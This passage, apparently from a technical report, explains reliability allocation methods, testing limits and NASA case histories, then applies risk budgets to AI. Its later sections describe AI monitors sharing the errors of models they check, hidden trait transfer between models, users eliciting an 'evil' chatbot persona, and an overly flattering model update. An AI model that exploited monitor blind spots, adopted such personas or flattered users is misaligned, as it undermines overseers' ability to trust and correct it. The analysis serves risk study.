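The review's version of the AGREE formula defines N as the number of subsystems, but the Department of Defense defines it as the number of modules in the whole system. For a system with four subsystems and 300 modules, using the number of subsystems would allow 75 times too many failures. PTC's *AGREE Allocation Method Calculations*, a help page for reliability software, avoids this problem by using subassemblies for both counts in the formula. PTC also warns that AGREE may be a poor fit when some branches of a system have more levels than others. Counting subassemblies may then mean comparing large units with small ones.

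In *Reliability allocation technique for complex system of systems*, Varuvel and Pruno (2018) object that AGREE misses the system's target whenever an importance factor is below 1. The objection holds only if the target also counts failures that the system survives.

### A rule for choosing

Before choosing a method, designers should draw each redundant group as a single block and give shared causes of failure a block of their own. They can then go down this list and stop at the first line that describes their situation:

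1. They can estimate the cost of improving each subsystem to within about a factor of two. Use cost-weighted allocation.
2. They have failure records for similar subsystems. Use ARINC, after multiplying each failure rate by the subsystem's operating hours.
3. They have a preliminary parts list. Use the ARINC formula with rates from a parts count, or AGREE if the modules are much alike.
4. They have only a concept, but their engineers have built similar equipment. Use the feasibility method.
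5. They know only which blocks the system will have. Use equal apportionment.

On lines 2 to 4, they should average the result with equal shares unless they have reason to think the subsystems that fail most are also the most expensive to improve.

The list runs roughly from the latest stage of a project to the earliest. Lines 5 and 4 suit the concept stage, line 3 suits preliminary design, and line 1 usually has to wait until engineers have something whose cost they can estimate. The timing of line 2 depends more on the product's history, because it needs good failure records. Designers may have these on the first day for a new version of an old radio, but may not have them for a new kind of spacecraft until it flies.

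A system whose subsystems differ in importance doesn't have to use AGREE, because designers can apply importance factors to the other methods too. With ARINC or the feasibility method, they divide each subsystem's allowance by its importance factor, w_i. Cost-weighted allocation needs a different adjustment, because the designers now have to keep the sum of w_i·q_i within Q. For the cost curve a_i/q_i, the cheapest goals are

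q_i = Q · √(a_i/w_i) / (√(a1·w1) + … + √(an·wn))

If C's importance factor were 0.25 and the others stayed at 1, C could fail in 9.2 percent of missions instead of 3.75 percent. The other three subsystems would also get easier goals, because C's failures would use up less of the budget. Designers should use these formulas only where the importance factors are determined independently of the allocation, as in the earlier navigation-aid example.

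### How the rule compares with published advice

NASA's review, *Applicability and Limitations of Reliability Allocation Methods* (Cruz, 2016), supports choosing a method by design stage. It explains that allocation often begins at the conceptual stage, and that designers can consider other methods as they learn more about the components and the operating environment. Cruz sorts the methods into two families, weighting factors and optimal allocation, and says they can give reasonable approximations when engineers apply them properly, but that engineers who don't understand a method's assumptions and limits may get unrealistic results. The four-subsystem example illustrates the warning, since AGREE needed far more information than equal apportionment and produced a division that cost 28 percent more.

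The Department of Defense distinguishes the methods by how well the designers have defined the subsystems and how much rigour they want. In *Reliability allocation methods*, Di Bona and Silvestri (2020) propose a guideline based on the application, the available resources and the accuracy required, and they also list budget and time for experiments as factors. The required accuracy is a sensible addition to a rule based on data, because an elaborate study of costs might not pay for itself. If costs rise as slowly as Alexander's figures suggest, every method in the example costs less than 5 percent more than the cheapest.

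Advice on the cost-weighted methods is less consistent. *Assessment of Reliability Allocation Methods for Electronic Systems* quotes a claim that dynamic programming is impractical with more than three variables, but Spivey used it successfully on 20 subsystems in 1969. The claim is more plausible if "variables" means separate limits, such as cost, weight and volume, because the calculation must track every combination of them.

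The review's main conclusion is that the concept of reliability allocation is "faulty" and that designers should instead estimate the reliability of the available subsystems and select ones that together meet the system's goal. Pecht, one of its co-authors, also helped write the criticisms of the military prediction handbook.

The advice is good for a product made of off-the-shelf parts. A laptop maker can't set a reliability goal for a memory chip that is already on sale, but it can choose between chips, and it still has to decide where to pay for better parts. If it lists the price and reliability of each option and looks for the cheapest combination that meets the system's goal, it is doing cost-weighted allocation with a catalogue instead of a cost curve.

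Designers can't select a subsystem that nobody has built yet, such as a truck's new transmission. The review itself recommends better allocation methods for electric and autonomous vehicles, which would make little sense if designers could always select finished parts.

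## Checking the allocated goals and revising them

Designers have to divide a reliability goal when they know least about the system. As they work, they learn which subsystem goals are too strict or too lenient and which assumptions were wrong. In its 1988 handbook, the Department of Defense called allocated goals "tentative only" and told designers to adjust them as soon as more detailed work revealed a problem.

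### Predicting, comparing and reallocating

Designers predict each subsystem's failure rate from the current design, compare it with the goal, and test the hardware once it is available. If a goal is unrealistic, they change the design or divide the system's reliability goal differently, and repeat the comparison.

Relaxing one goal makes others stricter. In the earlier ARINC example, three subsystems had to share 0.005 failures per hour, and subsystem 2's goal was 0.000625. Suppose its team finds that the lowest failure rate anyone can achieve is 0.0008. That leaves 0.0042 for the other two. Dividing this in proportion to their past failure rates gives subsystem 1 a goal of 0.0018 and subsystem 3 a goal of 0.0024, each 4 percent stricter than before.

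Designers have to compare every subsystem with its goal, because a good total can hide large errors in individual subsystems. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) includes goals and predictions for the S-IVB, an upper stage of the Saturn rockets, on an early test flight. The table converts them to failures per 10,000 flights.

| Subsystem | Allowed by the goal | Predicted |
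|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Propulsion | 220 | 150 |
| Flight control (hydraulic) | 0.33 | 28 |
| Flight control (auxiliary propulsion) | 2.8 | 59 |
| Electrical | 1.6 | 100 |
| Thermal conditioning | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Separation from the stage below | 280 | 2.3 |
| Whole stage | 500 | 340 |

The stage meets its goal, with a predicted reliability of 0.966 against a required 0.95. But both flight control systems and the electrical system miss their goals by factors of 21 to 85. The stage still meets its goal only because the separation system has more than half the budget and uses less than 1 percent of it. If the separation system only just met its own goal, the stage's reliability would fall to 0.94. A new allocation should therefore tighten the separation system's goal as well as relax the other three.

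*R&M Allocation and Apportionment*, a chapter of the UK's *Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems* (2011), advises designers to label each block in the diagram with its goal, its operating time, its development risk and the assumptions behind the figures. (R&M stands for reliability and maintainability.) Someone who later changes an assumption can then see which goals depend on it.

### When a goal is out of reach

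If reallocation can't make every goal achievable, the Department of Defense suggests that designers find more reliable parts, simplify the design so that it has fewer parts, run parts below their rated load, or add redundancy where the other three don't work.

Derating, or running parts below their rated load, helps because most parts fail less often under less stress. Engineers can derate a part by reducing the stress on it, but choosing a stronger part is usually more practical. If they derate too far, they pay for much stronger parts than the equipment needs. The UK manual also lists changes to a part's surroundings, such as mounts that absorb vibration, and to the way crews maintain the equipment.

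Redundancy has a disadvantage that the other remedies don't. The Rome Air Development Center's *RADC Reliability Engineer's Toolkit* (1988) explains that redundancy improves mission reliability but reduces basic reliability, because the extra units also fail and need repair. Carrying two radios instead of one roughly doubles the number of radio repairs, even if the crew almost never loses contact.

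When none of this is enough, the 1998 edition of the handbook, *MIL-HDBK-338B*, suggests discussing trade-offs with the customer. The customer might accept a lower goal or a shorter mission, for example. Each of these remedies changes the assumptions behind the allocation, so the designers have to repeat it.

The problem can also come from equipment the customer supplies. Military buyers often supply some of the equipment, and designers tend to use its specified failure rate in their calculations. The Department of Defense warned in 1988 that the rate in service was usually much higher. In one of its examples, five subsystems share a budget of 35,120 failures per million hours, which gives a reliability of 0.90 over three hours. One subsystem is allocated 4,270 of those failures. If the customer supplied that subsystem and it actually failed 9,000 times per million hours, the system's reliability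 would drop to 0.887 even if the contractor met its goals for the other four. To bring reliability back to 0.90, the contractor would have to reduce those four failure rates to 15 percent below their goals.

The opposite error is expensive too. If the customer's equipment is better than its specification, the contractor will be working to needlessly strict goals.

### How much testing a goal needs

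Predicted failure rates are often badly wrong, so a team needs tests or service records to show that it has met its goal. The length of the test depends on the failure rate.

Suppose an item with a constant failure rate λ runs for T hours. The probability that it doesn't fail is exp(−λT). The testers want a test so long that an item with a failure rate of λ or worse would have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through it without a failure:

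exp(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3/λ

If an item runs for about 3/λ hours without failing, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below λ per hour. For a rate of one failure per thousand hours, this takes about 3,000 hours, or four months. For one failure per billion hours, it takes about three billion hours, or 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to about 340 years.

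The same rule applies to independent trials, such as rocket launches or evaluations of an AI model. Showing that something fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 successes in a row.

Items that meet the limit often fail such a test. An item whose failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 percent chance of finishing without a failure, and one at a tenth of the limit has a 74 percent chance. A team that has to demonstrate a failure rate should therefore design for a much lower one. A test that allows one failure must run for about 4.7/λ hours.

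Allocation increases the testing required, because each subsystem's permitted failure rate is lower than the system's. In the ARINC example, the whole system needs 600 failure-free hours to demonstrate its rate of 0.005 failures per hour, while subsystem 2 alone needs 4,800 hours to demonstrate its original goal. Testing the whole system checks the overall goal faster, but it can't show whether each team has met its own goal.

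Testers can shorten a test by accepting less confidence. In 1965, NASA approved the H-1 rocket engine after tests demonstrated a reliability of 0.9946 with 50 percent confidence. The goal was 0.99 at the same confidence. If no engine failed, that result would take about 128 firings. At 95 percent confidence, the same firings would demonstrate a reliability of only 0.977.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

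*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined whether developers could avoid such long tests. It considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for more than a million years before it failed, and ten thousand copies running together would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

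Developers may not save enough testing time by fixing bugs as they find them and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended each program's trend until it reached the required reliability. At an assumed ten inputs per second, finding just the last of the necessary bugs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

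Running several versions of the software and taking a majority vote doesn't solve the problem either, because testing can't rule out small amounts of dependence between the versions. If they failed together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it.

Butler and Finelli concluded that society must either accept reliability goals low enough to test or give up on proving reliability by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concluded that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

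These arguments apply to extreme goals and to software that handles many inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month could be tested in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

In a paper for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues for measuring software reliability wherever possible, because engineers who leave it out may spend money on the wrong part. In Ashmore's example, a hazard occurs if mechanical part C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup, B, both fail. B fails with probability 0.01 and C with probability 0.00001. Analysts often give software an implausibly low failure probability, such as 10^−31, which makes C look responsible for almost all the risk. But if the evidence only supports a figure of 0.01 for the program,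 and it and B fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 times. That is ten times as often as C fails, so the engineers should improve the program or its backup first.

An estimate within a factor of ten would be good enough for such decisions. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore's test system checked 320 cases per second on each processor core, so 32 cores would need less than four hours to test all 134 million inputs of a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. For larger programs, 4.61 million tests without a failure would support a failure probability of at most one in a million with 99 percent confidence, provided that the tests resemble real use and the testers can recognise a wrong answer.

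Ashmore agrees that real-time software is much harder to measure, since by the same calculation it would need 4.61 million hours of testing. The dispute is therefore mostly about which programs are worth measuring.

### Giving software a share of the budget

According to the UK manual, designers cannot apportion reliability to software as they do to hardware, because the passage of time doesn't make software fail and there is no standard method for predicting its failures. Without one, designers have no prediction to compare with a goal. They should still make an allowance for failures that software causes.

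The first reason is weaker than it looks. A program fails when it receives an input that it handles wrongly, and in use those inputs arrive over time. Butler and Finelli show that if each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, the failures follow the constant-rate formula, with

λ = inputs per hour × probability of failure per input

A program that receives ten inputs a second and fails on one in a billion has a failure rate of 0.000036 per hour. Designers can put this rate in a budget alongside a pump's failure rate.

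The second reason is more serious, because ARINC needs a predicted or observed failure rate for every subsystem. Hughes Aircraft developed methods for Rome Laboratory that covered prediction, allocation and testing for systems containing both hardware and software. But a share of the budget is useful only if someone can check it. A team can test whether software meets a share of one failure in 1,000 hours within months. A share of one failure in a billion hours is too small to test, so the figure is an assumption and the designers need other protection, such as a mechanical backup.

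### Apollo

NASA set goals of 0.90 for mission success and 0.999 for crew safety for an Apollo Moon landing. It also gave a mission-success goal to each stage of the rocket and each part of the spacecraft.

| Part | Goal in the programme specification | Figure based on contracts, mid-1965 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.95 | 0.907 |
| Second stage | 0.95 | 0.916 |
| Third stage | 0.95 | 0.941 |
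| Instrument unit | 0.99 | 0.992 |
| Command and service module | 0.96 | 0.964 |
| Lunar module | 0.98 | 0.987 |
| All six multiplied | 0.80 | 0.74 |

The goals in the specification multiply to only 0.80, so the mission could miss its goal of 0.90 even if every contractor met its own. The contracts widened the gap, because the goals for the first and third stages assumed a reliability of 0.999 per engine and the engine contracts required less. NASA's corrected figures imply about 0.99 per engine, or ten times as many failures as the goals assumed.

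NASA used the corrected figures to calculate a mission-success probability of 0.73 (slightly below the product in the table) and a crew-safety probability of 0.96. The chance of losing the crew was therefore 40 times what the goal allowed. NASA also did not meaningfully consider the launch complex, the ground support network or the crew's own actions in its analysis.

The two goals led to very different priorities inside the lunar module. This table shows the permitted failures per 100,000 missions for four of its ten subsystems.

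| Subsystem | Failures that end the mission | Failures that kill the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance and control | 930 | 12.5 |
| Electrical power | 185 | 8.4 |
| Descent engine | 92.5 | 0.2 |
| Environmental control | 55.4 | 18 |
| Whole lunar module | 1,300 | 50 |

Guidance and control accounts for about 70 percent of the permitted mission failures. Environmental control, which kept the astronauts alive, accounts for only 4 percent of the mission failures but more than a third of the permitted crew losses.

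The probability of crew safety could be higher than that of mission success because the astronauts could often abandon the landing and return home. NASA based the allocation on a plan for aborting in each phase of the flight. On the way to the Moon, for example, the lunar module's descent engine was the backup for the spacecraft's main engine. The Apollo 13 crew used this backup in 1970 after an explosion in the service module.

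The numerical goals did affect the design. NASA engineers used them in trade-off studies to decide how much backup equipment was necessary within the limits on time, cost and weight. Then, in a series of design reviews, they removed or reduced the points where one failure could do serious harm.

But *Apollo Spacecraft Reliability Program Control* explains that NASA deliberately avoided relying on the numbers alone. Its author, Levine, headed the reliability branch at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston. Designers there also had to ensure that no single failure would kill the crew or force them to abort. Every failure in testing needed a specific correction, and NASA's policy was not to fly a spacecraft with an unresolved failure. These rules didn't depend on probability estimates, so it's hard to say how much of Apollo's success came from the allocation.

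There were too few flights to settle the question either. Six of the seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. A result at least that good would happen 85 percent of the time if the true reliability were 0.90 and 40 percent of the time if it were 0.73. Demonstrating the crew-safety goal of 0.999 would have taken about 3,000 flights without a death.

A fire during a launch-pad rehearsal in 1967 killed the three astronauts who died in the programme. Jones, in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, says NASA had failed to anticipate it. The mission profile for the 1965 allocation started at lift-off, so the budget had no share for accidents before launch.

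### The Space Shuttle and later spacecraft

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

The flights before the accident could not support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. There had been 24 without a loss, which is only enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk per flight was below about 1 in 8. Supporting the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

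By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, it had flown 135 times and NASA had lost two orbiters, about one every 68 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39 percent if the engineers' figure was right, and less than one in a million if the managers' figure was right.

An error of this size can change what designers think is worth building. A launch escape system would hardly seem worth its weight if the risk were 1 in 100,000, but at 1 in 100 it might well save a crew during the life of the programme.

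After Challenger, NASA adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of individual failures into an estimate for the whole mission. Jones says NASA did this to get more accurate figures. But NASA later dismantled much of its traditional reliability engineering, and the loss of Columbia and several failed Mars missions followed.

For commercial spacecraft carrying crews to the International Space Station, NASA set a limit of 1 in 270 on the probability of losing the crew during a 210-day mission. That is about four times stricter than the Shuttle's record. Showing through flights alone that a spacecraft meets the limit would take about 800 missions without a loss, so NASA has to rely mainly on analysis and tests of the parts.

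### Signs that an allocation has failed

A goal that stays the same while the design changes is an early sign of trouble. This can easily happen once the goals are in contracts, because a supplier may charge for any change. The Apollo engine contracts show how much the documents can differ. A buyer can reduce the risk by including dates for reviewing the goals in each contract and by recalculating the system's reliability from the contracts.

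Spare margin can also disappear without anyone noticing. The UK manual advises designers to leave some spare capacity in each item's specification to allow for shortfalls. In an invented example, a system may fail 5 times per 1,000 hours. Its designers allow three subsystems 1.5 failures each and hold back 0.5. Each subsystem then goes over its limit by 0.2, and each team assumes that the margin will cover it. The overruns total 0.6, which is more than the margin, so the system misses its goal. To prevent this, one person should control the margin and record every use of it.

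The most tempting way to meet a goal is to reclassify failures. Suppose a radio has a goal of 100 hours between failures and fails 14 times in a 1,000-hour test. Its mean is 71 hours, so it misses the goal. If the contractor persuades the buyer that four of the failures were the maintenance crew's fault, the calculated mean rises to 100 hours and the radio passes, but its users will still have a failure every 71 hours on average.

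Some exclusions are fair, since a contractor can't prevent every mistake by a maintenance crew. The Rome Air Development Center distinguishes contractual reliability, which counts only failures within the contractor's control, from operational reliability, which also includes the effects of installation, surroundings and maintenance. The buyer has to convert the operational goal into a contractual one before signing the contract. If the users need 100 hours between failures and the buyer expects 4 of every 14 failures to have causes outside the contractor's control, the contract should require 140 hours.

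## Whether AI hazard sources can be separated and treated as independent

Engineers can divide a truck's reliability goal because they can list its subsystems and put a team in charge of each. Dividing a limit on harm from AI likewise requires a list of hazard sources, meaning things that can cause that harm. A hazard source could be a model, a deployment (a model used in a particular product), a developer, or a route to harm such as an AI-assisted cyberattack.

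### What counts as one source

The length of the list depends on whether someone counts underlying models or products. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic offers it to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The pair would be one entry in a list of underlying models and two in a list of products.

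Fable users might also get answers from any of three models, counting Fable itself. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most applications automatically send a question to an older model, Opus 4.8, if the cybersecurity safeguards flag it, and to Opus 5 if the biology safeguards do.

How products are counted affects how much risk each developer is allowed to cause. Suppose a regulator divides a risk limit equally among ten products from ten developers. If one developer releases its model under a second name with different safeguards, there are eleven products, and that developer's share rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent. The radio designers did the same thing when they split the transmitter into two blocks.

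Counting developers would remove this loophole and make a particular company responsible for each share, but a company with one small model would get the same allowance as a company with a dozen large ones. Counting routes to harm is useful to a regulator worried about one kind of catastrophe, but no single company controls a route. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) instead distinguishes failures of one widely used model, linked failures of several models, failures of models built into large platforms, and failures of models built into institutions such as finance and law enforcement. One faulty model that many banks use could fall into more than one of these categories, so a budget with a line for each might include it twice.

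The earlier remedy for shared causes also works here. The list could have separate entries for faults in the model underlying both Fable and Mythos, failures of Fable's safeguards, and misuse by organisations with access to Mythos. Anthropic would be responsible for all three, and faults in the shared model would count only once.

### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies can also share faults. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure how often two models cause them together, so researchers have studied ordinary mistakes instead.

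In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models that had answered 12,032 questions, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. Among 71 models on another set of 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture matched more often. For one model from Google and one from the company Writer, their wrong answers matched more than 99 percent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

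More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across model families and academic subjects. If the trend continues, the most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous, will be the least independent of one another.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since a multiple-choice question may have one especially tempting wrong answer. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

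But models share errors even when they aren't choosing from listed answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 models that made rough numerical estimates. Between pairs of models, errors had an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Measures less sensitive to extreme values gave 0.64 to 0.67. Errors were not clearly more alike within model families than between them. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

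For redundant safeguards, the important figure is how often they all fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 8 percent.

Chen also proved that correlations between pairs of models cannot determine this figure. A small invented example shows why. Three models answer four questions, and each gets two wrong:

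| | Model A is wrong on | Model B is wrong on | Model C is wrong on | All three are wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | question 1 |
| Case 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | none |

In both cases, each pair of models gets exactly one question in four wrong together, as expected if the models failed independently. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. A regulator who checked the models only in pairs would see no difference between the two cases.

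All these studies counted wrong answers on tests. Two models that give the same wrong answer about a law might respond very differently to someone planning an attack. But a weakness in one model's safeguards may also recur in several others. The evidence is strong enough to reject independence as a default assumption, but it doesn't provide a correlation that could be used in a risk budget for catastrophes.

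### Traits passed on through training

Developers often train one model on the output of another, which can create a link between the two that is hard to detect. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sets out the steps. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences, and train a "student" model on the results. When they ask the student about animals, it sometimes prefers cats too, though its training data never mentioned them.

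Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect, in its title, to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect without LoRA in a 160-million-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards.

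They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be related for the preference to pass between them. The table shows how often the student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal than any student in a comparison group, and the typical size of the increase when it did.

| Teacher and student | Share of training runs | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
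| Same design, but different starting values and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Preferences can pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. The greater concern for reliability allocation is a developer that starts from another company's model and trains on that company's output. Its product might inherit a trait that nobody could find by reading the training data. It is uncertain how far this applies to dangerous traits in large models, because Tang and colleagues mostly studied small models' preferences for animals.

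The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that this holds for vendors in general because they train on overlapping public text, build on common models and use the same tests. It recommends measuring the dependence between models, and doing so again whenever a developer updates one of them.

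### Ten models and one flaw

An invented example shows how dependence affects an allocation. A regulator allows each of ten models a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a serious failure. The table compares three possibilities.

| | At least one model fails | All ten fail in the same year | Expected failures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^50 | 0.0001 |
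| All ten share a tenth of their failures | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in a million | 0.0001 |
| All ten share one flaw and always fail together | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |

The ten allowances add up to 1 in 10,000, and as in any series system, the chance of at least one failure never exceeds that sum. A regulator who looked only at frequency would prefer all ten models to share one flaw, because a year with any failure would then be a tenth as likely.

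The sum doesn't limit how severe the harm can be. Suppose each of ten models schedules treatment for a tenth of a country's hospitals. If one model fails, neighbouring hospitals can take the urgent patients. If all ten fail together, there is nowhere to send them, and the harm may be far more than ten times as great. The expected number of failures doesn't reflect this difference either, because it is the same whether the models fail separately or together, as long as each model's failure probability is unchanged.

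The regulator could deal with this by also limiting the chance that all ten models fail together, for instance to 1 in 10 million per year. The shared flaw would then need its own entry in the budget, and it could take up no more than a hundredth of each model's allowance.

Insurers already have to consider whether losses will occur together, because many simultaneous claims can ruin a company that could easily pay them one at a time. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). A flaw in one company's model could quickly reach every application built on it. Insurers have responded by excluding large outages at model providers from their policies and by limiting cover to tens of millions of dollars.

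### Safeguards counted as redundant

Dependence causes much larger errors when developers rely on several safeguards to back each other up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safety techniques, each of which fails with probability 0.1. Harm occurs only if all ten fail. If they are independent, the probability is

0.1^10 = 0.0000000001

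or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is still 0.1, and nine of the ten techniques add nothing.

Even a modest overlap in the causes of failure removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from causes that defeat all ten, the beta-factor model gives a probability of about 0.01 that all ten fail. That is 100 million times the figure for independent techniques.

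To find out how much overlap there might be, Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques with seven conditions that could make such techniques fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in what AI systems can do and developers' unwillingness to accept a technique's drawbacks, such as a less useful product. They tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques, although the techniques also differ noticeably. Because the analysis was theoretical, it can't be used to estimate the shared fraction. It also left out monitoring and governance controls, which may fail for different reasons.

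Monitoring also has a dependence problem when one AI model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others' answers, as developers often do. The graders tended to make the same mistakes as the models they graded, so they marked many wrong answers as correct and overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. A developer who treats a model and its monitor as independent safeguards will therefore be too optimistic about their combined reliability.

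Even without evidence of independence, a developer can assume that the probability of all the safeguards failing together is no higher than the probability of the most reliable one failing. In the ten-technique example, this guarantees only that the joint failure probability is at most 0.1, so any lower figure needs evidence about how the techniques fail together.

### Harm from interactions

Some failures can't be attributed to a single model. Trout and colleagues describe a small example from early 2023, when users persuaded Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched for information, which made the persona easier to bring out again. Nobody designed this loop, and it depended on the users and the social media sites as well as the chatbot.

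Financial markets could produce more expensive feedback loops. If many trading agents sell when a price falls, their sales push it down further and they sell again, even though each may be following a sensible rule. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated markets in which language-model agents behaved similarly enough to create risks that a test of any single agent would miss. The experiments did not show what happens as the number of agents grows, and real markets have institutions that might dampen or worsen the effect.

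Agents can also reinforce each other's errors when they exchange messages. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a group of agents built on one model may share a misconception and settle on it during a debate. Adding more copies of the same agent then increases the group's confidence without improving its accuracy.

Stricter goals for individual models would not necessarily prevent any of this, just as more reliable legs would not have saved the Mars Polar Lander. A regulator could reserve part of the budget for interactions, as a spacecraft's designers can. But no single organisation is in charge of how two banks' trading agents interact, as one is for a spacecraft's parts. Trout and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that would slow or isolate groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. The operator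 of these circuit breakers could take responsibility for at least some of the interaction budget.

### Attackers who switch targets

If a model's failures come from people who are deliberately looking for a way to cause harm, improving another part of the system may make the model fail more often, because those people may turn to the model instead. This differs from hardware, where a pump doesn't fail more often because someone has improved the valve beside it.

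Suppose that 100 attackers a year try to misuse ten equally capable models. Ten attackers try each model, and each attack has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Every model then has an annual risk of 1 in 100,000, which is exactly its goal, and the total risk is 1 in 10,000. Now suppose nine of the developers improve their safeguards and cut the chance of success to one in ten million, while the tenth changes nothing.

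| | Risk from the nine improved models | Risk from the tenth model | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| After it, if the attackers stay where they are | 0.000009 | 0.00001 | 0.000019 |
| After it, if they all move to the tenth model | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the attackers move, the nine developers' spending has not reduced the total risk. The tenth developer now misses its goal by a factor of ten, although its model is as safe as before.

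The sum of the ten risks is still correct in the last row. The trouble is that nobody can give a model an annual risk without knowing how well protected the other nine are. If there are N attackers a year, each attacks once, and s_i is the chance that an attack on model i succeeds, complete switching makes the total approximately

N × (the largest s_i)

To keep this within a limit Q, an attack on any model must have at most a Q/N chance of success. The regulator should therefore set the same maximum chance of success per attack for every model. Cost-weighted allocation allows more failures where improvement is expensive, so attackers would know which models to target. ARINC would have the same problem because it gives the largest allowance to the source with the worst record.

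Complete switching is the worst case when each attacker makes one attempt. Real attackers may not know which model is weakest, or may be unable to access it. Someone who wanted to misuse Mythos, for example, would first need access through an approved organisation. Attackers also gain little by switching to a poorly protected model that isn't capable enough to help them, so a regulator could reasonably set that model a more lenient goal. None of this applies to accidents, because they don't involve an attacker choosing between models.

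### How much diversity remains

Defenders of separate goals can point out that developers differ in their data, training methods and safeguards, and that these differences have measurable effects. For 98.4 percent of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right. Chen found that combining models with less similar errors worked better than combining repeated answers from one model of the same quality.

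Ron and colleagues also found some diversity when they repeated the missile-program experiment with coding agents. They compared pairs of programs written by different agents. Of the 158 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, but 50 showed no tendency to fail together. However, programs that fail on different inputs aren't always independent. When Nogueira and colleagues inspected AI-written code by hand, they found that different patterns of failure often came from the same fault.

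Companies that use AI can also create diversity. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a backup model from another provider, and each provider offers several families of models that tend to fail in different ways. Developers also replace their models and fix known weaknesses quickly, which gives a shared flaw less time to do harm. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o too flattering and withdrew it about a week later.

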